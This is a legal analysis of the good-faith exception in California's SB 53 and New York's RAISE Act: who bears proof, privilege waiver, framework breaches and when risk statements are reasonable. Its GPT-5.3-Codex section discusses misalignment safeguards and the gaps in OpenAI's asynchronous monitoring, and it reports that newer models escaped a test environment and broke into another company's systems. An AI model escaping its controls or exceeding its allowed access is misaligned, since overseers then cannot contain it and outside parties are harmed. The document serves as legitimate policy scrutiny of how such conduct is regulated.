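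| AI laws | Statements about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework | "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances" | A breach of the statement prohibition |

A federal appeals court applied Rule 175 in *Wielgos v. Commonwealth Edison* (1989), after a utility had underestimated what its nuclear reactors would cost. The court explained that companies produce a range of estimates internally and may publish the one they think best, as long as it has a reasonable basis. The other estimates can be evidence against the published one, but they don't automatically defeat it. An AI company's staff can disagree about a model in much the same way, and by this reasoning a developer doesn't act unreasonably just because one of its engineers was more worried than the system card suggested. The engineer's reasons would still matter, and a developer that ignored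 strong ones could lose the exception.

Rule 175 is a poor guide to statements about what a company has already done. It protects only predictions, which people can't check when they make them, so it would not protect a developer's false claim that it had run a test. The AI exception isn't limited to predictions, so the developer could at least try to show that the claim was an honest and reasonable mistake.

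Rule 175 also refers to statements that a company has "reaffirmed", a word that doesn't appear in the AI laws. A developer that repeats an old safety claim in a new system card has made a new statement and needs reasonable grounds for it at that time. If the developer instead leaves the old card on its website after learning that the claim is wrong, an attorney general would have to argue that this amounts to making the statement again.

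SB 253 is the closest comparable statute in time and place. Senator Wiener also wrote it, and the Legislature passed it two years before SB 53, so its wording may have influenced SB 53's exception. Its phrase "reasonable basis" concerns the evidence behind a figure, while "reasonable under the circumstances" is broader and leaves more room to argue about timing and setting.

The climate law also protects honest and reasonable mistakes only in a company's estimates of its suppliers' and customers' emissions, which are the hardest figures to get right because they depend on other businesses' data. It doesn't cover misstatements of emissions from the company's own operations, which the company can measure itself. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't distinguish in this way between claims about a model's hidden abilities and claims about the company's own conduct. A court could reach a similar result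 through the reasonableness test, by expecting a company to be more accurate about which tests it ran than about what its model might do.

Cases under SB 253 are unlikely to give developers early guidance. Companies don't have to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions until 2027, and until 2030 the state can penalize them only for failing to file those figures.

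## Who has to prove good faith, and what does claiming it expose?

Neither law specifies who has to prove good faith, and no court appears to have decided the question. Lawyers could read the good-faith clause as an exception or as part of the definition of a "materially false or misleading" statement. If it is an exception, the attorney general has to prove that the developer made a materially false or misleading statement, and the developer then has to prove that the statement was honest and reasonable. If it is part of the definition, an honest and reasonable statement is never "materially false or misleading", so the attorney general has to prove that the statement was dishonest or unreasonable.

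Because the clause requires both good faith and reasonableness, a developer with the burden of proof has to prove both, while an attorney general with that burden has to disprove only one.

The exception reading is stronger in both states, though a developer would have serious arguments against it, especially in California.

### Why the wording favors an exception

Both legislatures wrote that "this subdivision" does not apply to an honest and reasonable statement. That wording lifts the ban on such a statement but doesn't change the meaning of "false or misleading". When the legislatures wanted to narrow the terms "catastrophic risk" and "deploy", both wrote that the terms do "not include" certain things.

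The ban also makes sense without the clause, since a claim can be false even if the speaker had good reason to believe it. The U.S. Supreme Court used a similar test in the criminal case *United States v. Cook* (1872). If a prosecutor can define the offense accurately without mentioning an exception, the defendant has to raise and prove the exception.

The leading modern case, *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), is about age discrimination. A contractor that ran a naval nuclear laboratory laid off 31 salaried employees, 30 of them at least 40 years old, and 28 of the 31 sued. Federal law exempts "otherwise prohibited" decisions based on "reasonable factors other than age", and a lower court had required the employees to prove that the employer's factors were unreasonable. The Supreme Court reversed, and Justice Souter explained that whoever claims an exception to a statute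 normally has to prove that it applies, unless there are compelling reasons to think that Congress intended otherwise.

The employer had argued that the exemption merely elaborated on what employees already had to prove, which is close to the definition reading. The Court replied that reasonableness is a justification, separate from whether a layoff fell harder on older workers. By the same logic, whether a developer had good reasons for a claim about its model is separate from whether the claim was true.

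*Meacham* is an imperfect comparison. The AI laws lack the words "otherwise prohibited", which the Court treated as a clear signal, and state courts don't have to follow federal decisions about federal statutes. But California's rule is similar. Evidence Code § 500 makes each party prove the facts essential to its claim or defense, but it doesn't settle whether good faith is part of the claim or the defense. In *Simpson Strong-Tie v. Gore* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that a party claiming an exemption from a general statute has to prove that the exemption applies.

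### The case for the definition reading in California

A developer's most direct evidence is the September 11, 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It describes the clause twice. In the description that helps the developer, the bill "clarifies" that a materially false or misleading statement "does not include" one that was honest and reasonable.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the other description calls the clause an exemption and because the committee used "clarifies" rather loosely. For instance, the committee used the word to introduce the rule that lets developers redact trade secrets, which grants a permission and doesn't clarify anything.

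Legislative history can still matter. In *Public Employees Retirement System of Ohio v. Betts* (1989), the Supreme Court relied partly on it to hold that a provision that had looked like an affirmative defense was not one. But as Souter noted in *Meacham*, Congress amended the statute a year later to restore the defense and expressly assign the burden of proof.

A developer could also compare the clause with SB 53's whistleblower rules. Once an employee shows that protected activity contributed to a punishment, the employer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. The developer could argue that the Legislature knew how to assign a burden to developers and didn't do so for good faith. The attorney general would answer that the whistleblower provision had to be explicit because it sets an unusually high standard of proof, while the ordinary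 rule for exemptions applies without being stated. The act also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which makes a broad reading of an exception harder to justify.

The developer's best argument is probably constitutional. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sue charity fundraisers for fraud, partly because the state had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the fundraisers knew their statements were false and meant to mislead donors. A law that makes speakers prove their own good faith gives them much less protection, and a court might adopt the definition reading to avoid a First Amendment problem. I expect this argument to work better for a chief executive's essay about the dangers of AI than for a system card, because governments have more freedom to regulate companies' misleading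 claims about their own products.

### Exceptions and provisos in New York

New York courts have long distinguished between an "exception" and a "proviso". An exception is part of the clause that creates the rule, so the plaintiff has to allege that it doesn't apply. A proviso is a separate qualification, which the defendant has to raise and prove. Despite its name, the good-faith exception could be a proviso in this sense.

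O'Brien's opinion in *Rowell v. Janvrin*, an 1896 case about a shareholder's liability for a company's debt, is a standard authority. *Seydel v. Corp. Liquidating Co.* quotes its explanation that someone who relies on a clause containing an exception can't logically state a case without dealing with the exception.

The RAISE Act's ban is in one paragraph and its good-faith clause is in the next. The ban doesn't refer to the clause, even with a phrase like "except as provided below". This suggests that the clause is a proviso under the rule Goff quoted in *People v. Bailey* (1918), which applies even when a proviso is in the same section as the ban. *Cullinan v. Criterion Club* is especially close because it involved a liquor law that exempted certain clubs organized in "good faith". The court held that the defendants had to allege and prove that they qualified.

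More recent criminal cases help the developer. Breitel's opinion in *People v. Kohut* (1972) repeats the general rule that an indictment must rule out an exception in the statute that defines the crime, but usually not one found elsewhere. Freeman's *The Exclusionary Language in the NYC Administrative Code Provision Which Criminalizes Possession* (2019) reports that a New York appeals court held in *People v. Tatis* (2019) that an exclusion is a proviso if it depends on a source outside the statute. The good-faith clause is in the same statute as the ban and doesn't depend on any other law, so a developer could call it an exception under these cases.

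Even that might not shift the burden of proof. In *People v. Bradford* (1919), New York's highest court considered a civil penalty against a man who had refused to show a hunting license. Farmers and their families could hunt on their own land without one, and the state lost because it hadn't alleged that he wasn't a farmer. But Chief Judge Hiscock explained that the state only had to make the allegation. The defendant would then have had to prove that he qualified for the exemption, because he had "peculiar and almost exclusive knowledge" of the facts.

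*Bradford* is a useful precedent for the attorney general because it was also a civil penalty case. But it applies better to honesty than to reasonableness. A developer knows far more than the state about what its staff believed and which tests they ran, whereas outside experts can testify about what a careful developer would have done.

The attorney general can also point out that legislators dropped the 2025 bill's "knowingly" standard and put good faith in a separate paragraph. No committee analysis like California's supports the definition reading in New York, so the exception reading is probably safer there.

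### How a case would proceed

Suppose a large developer claims in its system card that its new model can't give expert-level help with making a nerve agent. Three months later, outside chemists get that kind of help from it.

The attorney general would probably begin by demanding documents. Attorneys general in both states can issue subpoenas before they sue, under California Government Code § 11181 and New York Executive Law § 63(12). In New York, the office that receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks must consider passing them to the attorney general. The developer doesn't have to prove anything yet, but it has a strong incentive to explain why its staff believed the claim. It should be careful, because the attorney general can later compare that explanation with the company's records.

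Who has the burden determines what the attorney general's complaint must allege. Under the exception reading, a California complaint must allege only that a large frontier developer made a materially false or misleading statement about a covered subject. Under the definition reading, it must also include facts suggesting that the developer was dishonest or unreasonable. Either way, a cautious attorney general in New York would allege that the exception does not apply, because the state lost *Bradford* over one missing allegation.

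The US Supreme Court considered a similar pleading question in a suit by Cornell University employees over their retirement plans. It held unanimously that the employees didn't have to address possible exemptions in their complaint, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025). Justice Alito wrote separately that surviving a motion to dismiss is "often the whole ball game" because discovery is so expensive, according to October Three, a retirement-plan consultancy. A defendant that loses the motion may settle even if it expects to win the case.

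In its answer, the developer can then deny that the statement was false and also plead that, if it was false, the developer believed it honestly and on reasonable grounds. On the exception reading, it needs to plead that belief because a defendant that leaves out an affirmative defense risks losing it, though courts often allow late amendments.

In discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The attorney general would want the test results, drafts of the system card, and messages between the people who wrote and approved it. The developer would want to know how the chemists got their result, since an unusual method could help show that its own testing was reasonable.

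At trial, the attorney general first has to prove that the claim was materially false or misleading. If the attorney general can't prove this, the case over that statement ends before the court considers the good-faith exception. A developer that loses on the exception can still use evidence of its honesty to argue for a smaller penalty, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

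### When the evidence is evenly balanced

In an ordinary civil case, a party proves a fact by showing that it is more likely true than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses.

Suppose the claim about nerve agents was materially false, but the developer's staff sincerely believed it. The parties still dispute whether the testing was reasonable. The developer's expert testifies that having trained chemists question the model for two weeks was normal practice at the time. The attorney general's expert replies that a careful company would also have tested a version of the model without its safety training, which would have revealed the danger. The judge finds the experts equally convincing.

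On the same evidence, the developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it has the burden of proof, because it hasn't proved that its claim was reasonable, but owes nothing for the statement if the attorney general has the burden.

| Was the developer honest? | Was the claim reasonable? | Winner if the developer has the burden | Winner if the attorney general has the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
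| Probably | Probably | Developer | Developer |
| Probably | Evenly balanced | Attorney general | Developer |
| Evenly balanced | Probably | Attorney general | Developer |
| Probably | Probably not | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Exact ties are rare, but missing evidence can have the same effect as a tie. The engineer who designed the tests may have left, or the company may have deleted the messages in which staff discussed the results. Neither law expressly requires a developer to keep its raw test results. Developers have a good reason to record what they tested and why they believed the results if they have to prove reasonableness, but poor records may help them if attorneys general have to disprove it.

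The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in *Meacham* that requiring employers to prove reasonableness makes cases "harder and costlier to defend". It concluded that employers should take that complaint to Congress, which had written the exemption in the usual form of an affirmative defense.

### What the developer has to reveal

Most of the relevant documents were never privileged. Test results and an engineer's dissenting memo are ordinary business records, and emailing them with a lawyer copied doesn't change that. The attorney general could demand many of them even if the developer never mentioned good faith, because they help show whether the developer's statement was false.

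When a developer pleads good faith, more of its internal records become relevant, including those that show who read a dissenting memo, why a bad result disappeared from a draft, and whether managers had seen similar problems in earlier models. A court can limit who sees trade secrets or dangerous technical details, but embarrassing documents may still become public at trial, where customers, shareholders and other plaintiffs can read them.

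Attorney-client privilege normally protects confidential communications in which a company seeks or receives legal advice. A developer's lawyers will probably have reviewed its system card. If the developer relies on their advice in court, it can lose the privilege, because it would be unfair to let it reveal the helpful parts and hide the rest.

*United States v. Bilzerian* (1991) goes further. Paul Bilzerian, an investor accused of securities fraud, wanted to testify that he had believed his actions were legal, without facing questions about what his lawyer had told him. The trial judge wouldn't guarantee that, and the federal appeals court that covers New York agreed, because his testimony would have opened the basis for his belief to questioning, including conversations with his lawyer. On that reasoning, a developer could expose its lawyers' advice simply by claiming it believed it had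 acted lawfully.

The same court later narrowed the rule in *In re County of Erie* (2008), holding that a party must actually rely on privileged advice to lose the privilege in this way. But New York's attorney general would probably sue in state court, where neither decision is binding. New York's state courts require more than relevance, and generally find a waiver only if a party has put the privileged communication itself at issue, so that the court can't judge the claim or defense fairly without it.

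California's rule is narrower than the one in *Bilzerian*. In *Southern California Gas Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1990), a state commission wanted to see a gas company's legal analysis while reviewing whether the company had acted reasonably under a contract. The California Supreme Court held that the company could defend its conduct as reasonable and still keep its privilege, because it hadn't put the content of its lawyers' advice in issue.

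A developer defending a claim about its model's abilities can usually rely on its scientists and test results, so it may not need its lawyers' advice. A claim about compliance is riskier. If a lawyer told the company that an internal review was enough, and the company relied on that advice when it announced that it had followed its framework, the advice may be its best evidence of good faith. Using it would probably waive privilege for the advice and related communications, including any warning from another lawyer. If the company keeps the advice secret in California, Evidence Code § 913 bars the judge or jury from holding that choice against it.

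Under the exception reading, the developer therefore has to prove good faith, and it puts its privilege at greater risk by raising the subject. Under the definition reading, the attorney general raises the subject, and a developer that merely denies acting in bad faith has a stronger argument that it hasn't waived privilege.

A developer that doesn't want to take this risk can leave good faith out of its answer and argue only that its statement was true or that any error was immaterial. It can also settle, since lawyers' fees for a long fight over internal documents could exceed a $1 million penalty. If developers settle, courts may not decide for some time who has to prove good faith.

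## Does the exception excuse a developer that breaks its own framework?

As both laws are worded, the exception does not excuse a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework. The developer can owe a penalty even if it honestly and reasonably believed it was complying. The exception can excuse only what the developer said about its compliance. But developers write their own frameworks, and a framework that leaves the important decisions to the developer's judgment can protect the developer about as well as the exception would.

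### Why the exception stops at statements

The exception applies only to "this subdivision", and the duty to comply with the framework is in a different one. The wording looks deliberate, because elsewhere in SB 53 the California Legislature wrote "this section" for the whole section and "this chapter" for the whole act. If legislators had wanted good faith to excuse a breach of the framework, they could have written "this section" here. The New York State Legislature distinguished between "subdivision", "section" and "article" in the same way.

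The exception also protects only "a statement". Skipping a test is conduct, so a court would have to stretch two words to excuse it.

The penalty clauses also suggest that the exception doesn't excuse a developer that breaks its own framework. A large developer is liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the clauses don't mention knowledge, intent or care. When legislators wanted to treat a developer as compliant, they said so expressly. A developer that puts its transparency report inside a system card is "deemed in compliance" with the reporting rule, and so is one that reports incidents under a federal standard the state has approved. Neither law has a similar rule for a developer that tried to follow its framework and failed.

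### Would a legislature punish an honest breach?

A developer could object that it makes no sense for a legislature to excuse a false statement but penalize the mistake that caused it. Suppose an engineer sets up a required test incorrectly, nobody notices, and the system card says that the company ran every test. If the mistake was reasonable, the exception excuses the statement in the card, but the attorney general can still seek up to $1 million for the faulty test.

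One argument for excusing honest misstatements but not honest breaches is that companies fined for honest misstatements would say as little as possible about risk, and these laws depend on their saying more. A fine for an honest breach, however, gives a company a reason to check that its staff are following the framework.

A company also has more control over following its own instructions than over whether its prediction about a new model is right. It wrote the instructions and can change them if they turn out to be unworkable.

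The exception still has a purpose under this reading. It protects honest claims about a model's dangers, which can be wrong even if the developer followed its framework. It also spares a developer that breached its framework a second penalty for an honest mistake in reporting the breach.

The developer's better argument is that if an honest mistake can cost $1 million, companies will write vaguer frameworks that are harder to break. That is a real problem, but it is a reason to amend the laws rather than to read extra words into them. California's legislators added "comply with" in the same round of late amendments that produced the exception, and they had already turned down industry's request to focus enforcement on material failures. They probably knew that the compliance duty would cover some honest mistakes.

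### Four cases

Suppose a developer's framework requires trained chemists to test every new model for two weeks before release. Assume that any false statement about the testing is material.

| What happened | Did it break the framework? | Did it make a forbidden statement? |
|---|---|---|
| The chemists tested for two weeks, and the company said so. | No | No |
| A scheduling error cut the testing to nine days, and the company honestly said that it had complied. | Yes | Only if the claim was unreasonable |
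| Managers cut the testing to nine days to meet a launch date, and the company said that it had complied. | Yes | Yes |
| The chemists tested for two weeks, but the company wrote that they came from an outside laboratory when they were its own staff. | No | Yes, unless the claim was honest and reasonable |

The exception can't remove all liability when a scheduling error caused a breach. If the company relied on a testing log that looked complete, its false claim may have been reasonable, and it would owe a penalty only for the breach. If nobody looked at the log, it could owe two penalties. In California, that would raise the maximum from $1 million to $2 million. In New York, the maximum could rise to $4 million, but only if a court treated the false claim as a "subsequent" violation. The statute doesn't settle whether two violations in one case count that way.

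The managers who deliberately cut the testing can't use the exception, because they knew the company's claim was false. They could have avoided the second penalty by admitting in the system card that the chemists had tested for only nine days, but that admission wouldn't have cured the company's breach of its framework.

By contrast, the company that misdescribed its chemists didn't break its framework, because the framework didn't require outside testers. Its whole defense depends on the exception.

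### Frameworks that depend on the developer's judgment

If a framework requires two weeks of testing, testing for only nine days is a breach no matter what the developer believed. If it requires "appropriate" testing, the attorney general has to prove that nine days wasn't appropriate. The developer can then defend itself with the same evidence of honest and careful judgment it would have used under the exception.

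OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its designated frontier AI framework under SB 53, has several clauses of this kind. The decision on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable" and tailors its safeguards to each model "as appropriate". It may release a model if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", which OpenAI itself sets.

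In other clauses, OpenAI makes firmer promises to put its models through a set of evaluations before release and to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. An attorney general could check the company's records to see whether it kept both promises, without disputing anyone's judgment.

OpenAI also has an older, stricter document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified strong enough safeguards. The newer document's top cybersecurity tier describes almost the same capability, but neither that tier nor the section on safeguards requires a halt.

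Anthropic also separates its legal commitments from its voluntary ones, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes that its legal framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while its more detailed policy is voluntary. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on the issue, so her description is not neutral.

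Her account of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows why a developer might avoid precise promises. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time on it. xAI argued that the rule didn't cover a model designed for coding. This happened before SB 53 took effect, but an attorney general who found a similar breach today would need little more than the published rule and the score.

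A clause in the framework that gives the developer discretion can protect it better than the exception does. Under the more likely reading of the exception, the developer has to prove that its statement was both honest and reasonable. The attorney general, however, has to prove that the developer broke its framework. A discretionary clause may also set a lower standard than the exception. A promise to apply the safeguards "we consider appropriate" might require only an honest opinion, although a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards suggests that outsiders can judge what is appropriate.

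Even then, the developer must actually make the judgment. If executives approved a release without looking at the test results, the company would have broken a framework that required a judgment based on all the evidence. The same would probably be true if they decided the risk was unacceptable and released the model anyway.

The attorney general could instead argue that a very vague framework does not itself comply with the law. That argument is easier to make in New York, which requires a detailed framework, than in California. According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53, the bill did "not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans.

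A developer can also change a commitment in its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the change. Suppose a company drops its requirement of two weeks of testing on Monday, releases a model on Tuesday after nine days of testing, and publishes the new framework three weeks later. It would argue that it complied with the framework in force on Tuesday. The attorney general would reply that the public could see only the old version, and that a developer must comply with the framework it has published. The text doesn't clearly settle this. The company would at least have to justify the change publicly and be careful about what it said before publishing it.

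### How honesty affects the penalty

Good faith can also reduce the penalty for a breach, as it can for a false statement. Neither law sets a minimum penalty, so a court could impose a token one on a company that missed a minor step by accident.

It is less clear that honesty should count if the breach was dangerous. A developer would argue that a deliberate violation is more severe than an accidental one. The attorney general could answer that "severity" describes the violation rather than the developer, so an accident that exposed thousands of people to danger is still severe. California's July 2025 draft took both knowledge and danger into account, so "severity" may cover both, but the draft doesn't show how much weight each should get.

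A small penalty can still matter in New York. If a court finds that a company broke its framework in good faith and fines it $10,000, that counts as its first violation, and the maximum penalty for the next one is $3 million.

### Is a false report a bad statement or a bad document?

When a report leaves out a required summary, an attorney general can avoid the exception by charging the report as an incomplete document. The same approach might work when the summary is included but wrong. Suppose a bug in a company's scoring software reverses the results of its weapons tests, so the company reports in its system card that the model failed eight of ten tasks when it actually completed eight. If the company had checked the software carefully and believed the results, the exception would probably protect the statement.

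But the attorney general could instead charge the company with failing to publish "a compliant document", arguing that a card with false results doesn't summarize the company's actual results. The legislative findings support this argument because they call for accurate information.

The developer's best response is the rule of interpretation that a specific provision governs a general one. The phrase "compliant document" could cover any defect in a report, while the statement prohibition specifically addresses falsehoods and has its own exception. If any false sentence made a report non-compliant, the attorney general could ignore the exception for system cards and state filings, where large developers make many of their most important claims about risk. The exception would then mainly protect interviews, blog posts and other voluntary statements.

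The attorney general could reply that this rule applies to provisions that conflict, and that these two don't. One requires developers to give the public certain information, and the other forbids them to mislead the public. The attorney general could also point out that the duty to publish a transparency report, like the compliance duty, is outside the subdivision that the exception applies to.

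That last argument is strong, but it treats two different cases alike. A company that skips a test and then denies skipping it has done two things wrong, but a company that publishes a wrong score has done only one, and the attorney general is just choosing how to classify it. The specific rule has more force in the second case because the Legislature has already decided when a false statement should be excused. For the same reason, the rule does little to help a company that broke its framework, since the penalty clause specifically covers that failure and the exception doesn't mention it.

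A court could give effect to both provisions by treating a report as non-compliant if it lacks a required summary, and judging an inaccurate summary under the prohibition on false or misleading statements. The company with the faulty software would then avoid a penalty, but a company that left out its weapons tests would not. Some cases would still be hard to classify, such as a one-line summary that gives the average score but omits the worst result. Until a court decides, a cautious attorney general would allege both violations, and a developer couldn't count on good faith to end the case.

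### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early accusation under SB 53 concerned a framework that OpenAI and its critics read differently. On February 5, 2026, the company published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, which covers a new model for writing software. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

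Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's denial in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

The disagreement is about one row of a table, in which OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of models with High cybersecurity capability. A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The entry for this safeguard contains no other condition. But in the column on risks, OpenAI writes that a model could escape the company's controls if it had High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

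The Midas Project read the safeguards as applying to any High model in large-scale internal use. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the table. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so a reader could match the misalignment safeguards to the risk that involves autonomy. But the entry already states when it applies, and that condition doesn't include autonomy. A second table has a separate row for long-range autonomy, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. If the first table also required autonomy, the two rows would largely repeat each other.

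An outside reading from before the dispute also favors the Midas Project. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The Midas Project's reading therefore seems better, but OpenAI's isn't absurd.

If the safeguards did apply, OpenAI would struggle to show that it had them. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous, so it didn't block harmful actions as they happened. It also acknowledged that this monitoring would not have been adequate for the report its framework calls for. The attorney general would still have to prove that the internal use was "large-scale".

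OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson said the model had completed the company's full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy, according to indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

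The system card has evidence for both sides on autonomy. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests for autonomy. The model passed 80 percent of the company's simulated cyberattack scenarios, compared with about 53 percent for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing center also saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of multi-stage cyber operations.

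California's attorney general didn't take a public position. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The argument resumed in July, after two newer OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). His question is fair for the newer models, but the incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. By August OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

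### How SB 53 would apply to the dispute

An attorney general would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework was binding. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as that framework. It isn't clear whether that document was in force in February. If it was, OpenAI could have broken the Preparedness Framework without violating the compliance duty. Nolan's press coverage described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in February but called the Preparedness Framework voluntary in July.

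The attorney general could answer that a company's label doesn't decide whether a document is a frontier AI framework. The Preparedness Framework seems to fit the act's definition. OpenAI could reply that the act requires only one framework, and that the older Preparedness Framework was written for a different purpose. It focuses on harms involving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above SB 53's thresholds.

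If the Preparedness Framework was binding and the Midas Project read it correctly, neither OpenAI's good faith nor its explanation of its reading in the system card would excuse the breach. OpenAI would resemble the company whose scheduling error cut its testing short, except that OpenAI's error would be misreading its own framework.

OpenAI's beliefs could still matter if a court used them to interpret the framework. Letting a company define an ambiguous promise by what it privately intended would give it something close to a good-faith defense. A court would do better to read the published text as a reasonable reader would, because the act requires publication so that people outside the company can see what it has promised, and those people don't know what it intended.

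If OpenAI's reading is correct, the dispute is about whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the attorney general would have to challenge a judgment that OpenAI made without a reliable test. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In this case, OpenAI's note in the system card gave its critics much of their evidence.

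The good-faith exception matters more for what OpenAI said. The company wrote in the system card's introduction that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards". A reader who stopped there might have assumed these included the misalignment safeguards. The later note corrects that impression, which makes it harder to call the card misleading and easier for OpenAI to show good faith.

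These statements could break the law even if the Preparedness Framework was voluntary, because the prohibition on false statements covers claims about a developer's "management of catastrophic risk", not just claims about the framework the law requires. A company can reduce what it must comply with by making only a vaguer document its legally required framework, but it still can't lie about following the stricter one. If it makes a false claim about the voluntary document, the exception could decide the whole case, because there may be no other violation to penalize.

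## When is a statement about an uncertain risk reasonable?

A developer's statement about an uncertain risk is probably reasonable if the developer claims no more than the evidence supports and discloses the weaknesses in that evidence that readers would want to know about. The best guidance comes from securities law, negligence law and the rules on expert witnesses. How much evidence a developer needs depends largely on how far other people can check its claim.

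### Four kinds of statement

Suppose a system card contains the four sentences in this table.

| Kind of statement | Example | How an attorney general could check it |
|---|---|---|
| What the company did | "Six virologists questioned the model for ten days." | Read the contracts, calendars and chat logs |
| What it measured | "The model answered 52 of 100 questions correctly." | Score the answers again |
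| What it judged | "The model does not cross our threshold for dangerous biological ability." | Ask other experts whether the evidence supports it |
| What it forecast | "We do not expect this model to make a biological attack more likely next year." | Wait, and even then the answer may be unclear |

A false claim about what the company did is the hardest to excuse, because the company can check its records. An accurate measurement can still mislead. For example, if the 100 questions were much harder than anything an attacker would need to know, a low score wouldn't show that the model was safe.

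Judgments leave more room for honest disagreement. Two careful virologists might disagree about whether the same score means the model is dangerous, so a court should accept a range of judgments as reasonable. Forecasts are even harder to assess because they depend on what other people do. If a developer estimates a 5 percent chance of an attack and one happens, the estimate may still have been right, so an attorney general would have to challenge the reasoning behind it.

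Developers can blur these differences by stating a judgment based on test results as if it were itself a test result, as in "The model cannot help anyone make a virus." Leaving out words like "in our judgment" leads readers to expect stronger evidence, and a court could reasonably require the developer to have it.

### When an opinion misleads

The leading US case on misleading opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. Before selling shares to the public, it told investors that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. Pension funds that had bought the shares sued under section 11 of the Securities Act, which doesn't require investors to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

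The Supreme Court held that a pure opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it later proves wrong, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015). But a company can be liable if it didn't sincerely hold the opinion. It can also be liable if it left out important facts about what it had investigated or knew, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the opinion. The reasonable-investor test is objective, according to Wisconsin Law Journal's *Securities* (2015).

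Justice Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but hasn't consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere, but investors would assume the company had consulted one. The company would also mislead them if it didn't disclose its lawyers' advice that the conduct was illegal.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) also held that a company doesn't mislead investors simply by stating an opinion and leaving out a fact that weighs against it, because reasonable investors don't expect every fact to support an opinion. For example, if six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company doesn't have to mention the doubts.

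An opinion can also contain a claim of fact. If a developer writes "we believe the model is safe because six virologists tested it", and only two did, the developer can't defend the false number as an opinion.

*Omnicare* doesn't fit the AI laws perfectly, because Section 11 covers an untrue statement of a material "fact", while the AI laws cover any materially false or misleading "statement" about catastrophic risk. An attorney general could therefore argue that a wrong judgment is a false statement even if the developer sincerely believed it, and that only the good-faith exception can excuse it. If a court followed *Omnicare*, a sincere judgment with a sound and fairly described basis would be neither false nor misleading, and the developer would win without the exception. The difference could decide a close case, because the developer probably has to prove that the exception applies.

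### What a reader assumes about a system card

Suppose a developer writes, "In our judgment, the model does not cross our threshold for dangerous biological ability." An official would probably assume that people who understand biology looked at the results, and that they tested a version of the model close to the one on sale. If the developer had tested only a weaker early version and didn't mention it, the judgment would mislead her. It would also mislead her if the developer ran the tests with its safety filters on and reported the results as a measure of what the model could do, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it.

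The developer doesn't have to report every doubt. If one of twelve reviewers thought the model was dangerous, the developer could probably leave that out, much as Omnicare could have left out the junior lawyer's doubts. But a court should consider the reviewers' expertise as well as their numbers. If the dissenter was the only virologist in the group, her view matters a lot in assessing how strong the basis for the judgment was.

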